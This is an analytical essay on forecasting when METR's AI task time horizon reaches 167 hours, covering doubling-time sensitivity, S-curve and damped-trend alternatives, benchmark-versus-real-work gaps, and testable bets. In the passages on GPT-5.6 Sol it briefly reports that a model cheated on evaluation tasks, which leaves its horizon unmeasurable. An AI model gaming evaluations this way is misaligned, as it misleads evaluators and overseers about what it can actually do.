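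### How far the dates move

METR's doubling times are 196 days for the whole series, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The table shows when the horizon would reach 167 hours at each pace, and how that date would change if the true starting value were twice or half the measured one.

| Doubling time | Start at 24 hours | Start at 12 hours | Start at 6 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | October 2026 | January 2027 | April 2027 |
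| 131 days | February 2027 | June 2027 | October 2027 |
| 196 days | August 2027 | February 2028 | September 2028 |

A factor-of-two error moves each date by one doubling time, which is 3 to 6.5 months. All nine dates are well before March 2030. Starting from 12 hours, the horizon would still reach the target by then if it doubled only every 13 months, half as fast as its long-run average. So the five-year forecast for the horizon is much more likely to hold than any particular date in the table.

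The doubling time depends on which tasks are used to measure it. When METR changed its tasks in January 2026, the doubling time for models since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. According to METR, estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the line steeper. With the old doubling time, the middle date in the table would be October 2027 instead of June 2027.

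In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) varied the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This is a good reason to trust the trend's slope more than its level. But METR may have had stronger people attempt the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are. This bias might change the slope, and the analysis could not test for it.

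Newer measurements don't give a better starting value automatically. METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more in March 2026. Starting from exactly 16 hours moves the dates by six weeks at most, though the true value may be higher. METR considered no figure for GPT-5.6 Sol reliable, because the result depends on how one scores its cheating. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives three:

- About 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure. With a 131-day doubling time, the horizon would reach 167 hours in November 2027.
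- About 71 hours if one leaves out the runs with cheating. The date becomes December 2026.
- More than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. The model would already have passed 167 hours.

A reader repeating the calculation should start from the November update by Kinniment and colleagues, which includes much longer tasks. According to its full title, however, the capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

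### What if the ceiling is 50 hours?

If the horizon instead followed an S-curve with an early doubling time of 131 days and a ceiling of 50 hours, it would never reach 167 hours. But for most of 2026, a reader could hardly have used the measurements to tell this curve from the exponential.

| Date | Exponential | S-curve |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| September 2026 | 38 hours | 25 hours |
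| December 2026 | 62 hours | 31 hours |
| June 2027 | 167 hours | 41 hours |

The two curves do not differ by a factor of two, the usual size of the measurement error, until December 2026. In November, Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cited an estimate of 30 to 40 hours for the most powerful available models. Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, had made the estimate by converting scores on Anthropic's capability index into hours. For that month, the S-curve gives about 30 hours and the exponential about 55, so the estimate is closer to the S-curve if it refers to 50% reliability. But an exponential with a doubling time of 196 days would have reached 33 hours, so the estimate fits slower exponential growth as well as it fits a plateau.

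The 50-hour ceiling is an arbitrary example rather than a forecast, but it shows why a single range of dates can't express all the uncertainty. Kwa and colleagues gave an 80% interval about two years wide, though it ends in mid-2031 in their introduction and mid-2030 in their discussion. A better forecast would give both a range of dates if growth continues and a probability that it doesn't. The table of nine dates suggests a range from roughly the end of 2026 to late 2028. The probability depends on a judgement about causes, which a curve fit can't supply.

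### Why 167 hours is not yet automation

Suppose an AI attempts tasks that each take a person 167 hours and succeeds at half of them, and a person does the failed ones from scratch. If checking each attempt takes 8 hours, the average task still needs 8 + 0.5 × 167 = 91.5 hours of human work, which is a large saving but still more than half the original time. If checking takes 80 hours, the average is 163.5 hours and the AI saves almost nothing.

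Requiring 80% reliability delays the milestone considerably. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 70 minutes at that level, which is 7.2 doublings short of 167 hours. Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizon grew about as fast as the 50% horizon, doubling every 204 days compared with 207. At doubling times of 89, 131 and 196 days, the 80% horizon would reach 167 hours in November 2027, August 2028 and December 2029 respectively, the last about three months before the deadline.

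METR's tasks are also tidier than most work, because a computer can score them. Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own staff's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that all six fell short of Epoch AI's standard for an employee, even the two with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. This evidence comes from one research institute, but a claim about automation needs evidence of this kind.

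Naam makes a broader case using data that OpenAI and Google published about their internal use of AI. He calculates that models succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after raising the OpenAI figure to allow for impossible requests and faulty tools. Horizons estimated from benchmark scores were 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. Part of that gap may come from whose working time is used to measure task length, since staff who know a project work much faster than contractors. If the 5- to 18-fold difference in speed measured on METR's own code applies here, the remaining gap is about 2- to 8-fold.

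A constant gap would only delay automation. At one doubling every 131 days, even an 8-fold gap would add only about 13 months. More seriously, Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the projections implied. If growth is slower on real work, the delay keeps getting longer. But staff may give better models harder tasks, which would hide some of the improvement.

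### What to assume when the causes are unclear

Forecasting researchers have tested a compromise between extending a trend and assuming that it will stop. In a *damped trend*, growth continues but shrinks by a fixed factor φ, between 0 and 1, in each period:

forecast h periods ahead = current level + (φ + φ² + … + φ^h) × latest growth per period

A damped trend continues in a straight line when φ is 1 and stops growing when φ is 0. In 1985 Everette Gardner and Ed McKenzie tested damped trends on 1,001 data series from Spyros Makridakis's forecasting competition. The damped forecasts were more accurate than those that extended a straight trend, particularly over longer horizons.

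Later competitions supported this result. In the 2018 M4 competition, which had 100,000 series, the average error was about 12.7% for the damped trend, 13.1% for a method with no trend and 13.8% for the straight trend. The damped trend's advantage was modest, but the straight trend did worse than assuming no trend. In a 2008 review, Robert Fildes and colleagues treated the damped trend as a benchmark that other methods should have to beat.

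These results apply to AI only loosely. Most of the series came from business, finance, economics and population statistics, and few of them grew exponentially for long. The M4 forecasts reached at most six years ahead for yearly data and 18 months for monthly data. Tests on technologies give less support for damping. Farmer and Lafond found signs that progress was slower than forecast, but only in forecasts more than 11 years ahead, and the IEA's solar projections were far too low because the agency assumed growth in installations would fade.

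Extending an exponential can also fail badly, even over ten days. On 1 February 2020, Makridakis and Fotios Petropoulos used an undamped exponential trend to forecast confirmed Covid-19 cases. Their central forecast for ten days later was about 209,000, but the actual number was about 43,000.

When the time-horizon trend is damped on a logarithmic scale, the forecast depends heavily on φ, the factor that multiplies the growth rate each month. Starting from 12 hours in February 2026 with a doubling time of 131 days, an undamped trend reaches a one-month horizon in June 2027. A φ of 0.98 delays that to October 2027, and a φ of 0.95 delays it to April 2029. With φ at 0.90, the horizon levels off at about 51 hours and never reaches one month. A few years of noisy measurements can't distinguish these values, so the damped default supports expecting some slowdown but doesn't show how much.

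In 2015, J. Scott Armstrong, Kesten Green and Andreas Graefe recommended damping a trend when the series is unstable, when known causes push against the trend, or when the forecast covers a longer period than the historical data. By these criteria, a forecast of the time horizon for 2027 needs little damping unless one expects growth in compute or reinforcement learning to slow, but a forecast for 2035 needs a lot.

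### Committing to a date and a value

In 1980 the economist Julian Simon bet the biologist Paul Ehrlich that five metals would be cheaper in ten years, after adjusting for inflation. Ehrlich thought a growing population would make them scarce. Simon won, and neither man could claim afterwards to have meant something else. But later research found that Ehrlich would have won in most ten-year periods between 1900 and 2008. Winning a bet with a single end date therefore may not show that the winner had the better theory.

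People who disagree about AI can make similar commitments, preferably for several dates. Someone who expects the horizon to keep doubling every 131 days projects 167 hours for June 2027. Allowing for a factor-of-two error, that person could agree to concede if no model has reached 83 hours by the end of that month. Someone who expects a plateau at 50 hours could agree to concede if any model has passed 100 hours by then. A result between 83 and 100 hours would refute neither forecast.

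If the projected exponential is slower, a reader must wait longer to distinguish it from the S-curve. With a doubling time of 196 days, the horizon would be about 73 hours at the end of June 2027, within a factor of two of the S-curve's 41 hours. By February 2028 the slower exponential would reach 167 hours and the S-curve only 47, so a reader could distinguish them by measurement.

Vague forecasts can become testable in the same way. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that growth will slow from its recent 10-fold a year, so its author could agree that growth of more than 5-fold during 2027 would count against the forecast. Someone who says only that growth must stop eventually, or that it will resume after any pause, has not made a testable forecast.

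The two sides also have to agree on who measures the horizon, at what reliability, and how to score cheating. Both could have claimed victory with GPT-5.6 Sol, one citing a horizon of 11.3 hours and the other a horizon of more than 270. They should decide in advance what happens if METR changes its tasks or can't produce a reliable figure. They could require the whole confidence interval to lie beyond the agreed value, but an interval as wide as Opus 4.6's, 5 to 66 hours, might leave the bet unsettled for years.

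The claim about automation needs a separate test on real work. Someone who expects automation by March 2030 could name a group of software companies and the share of their month-long tasks, say half, that AI will complete by then without a person redoing the work. Someone who doubts it could name the share that would change their mind. Both should choose their numbers before seeing the first companies' results.
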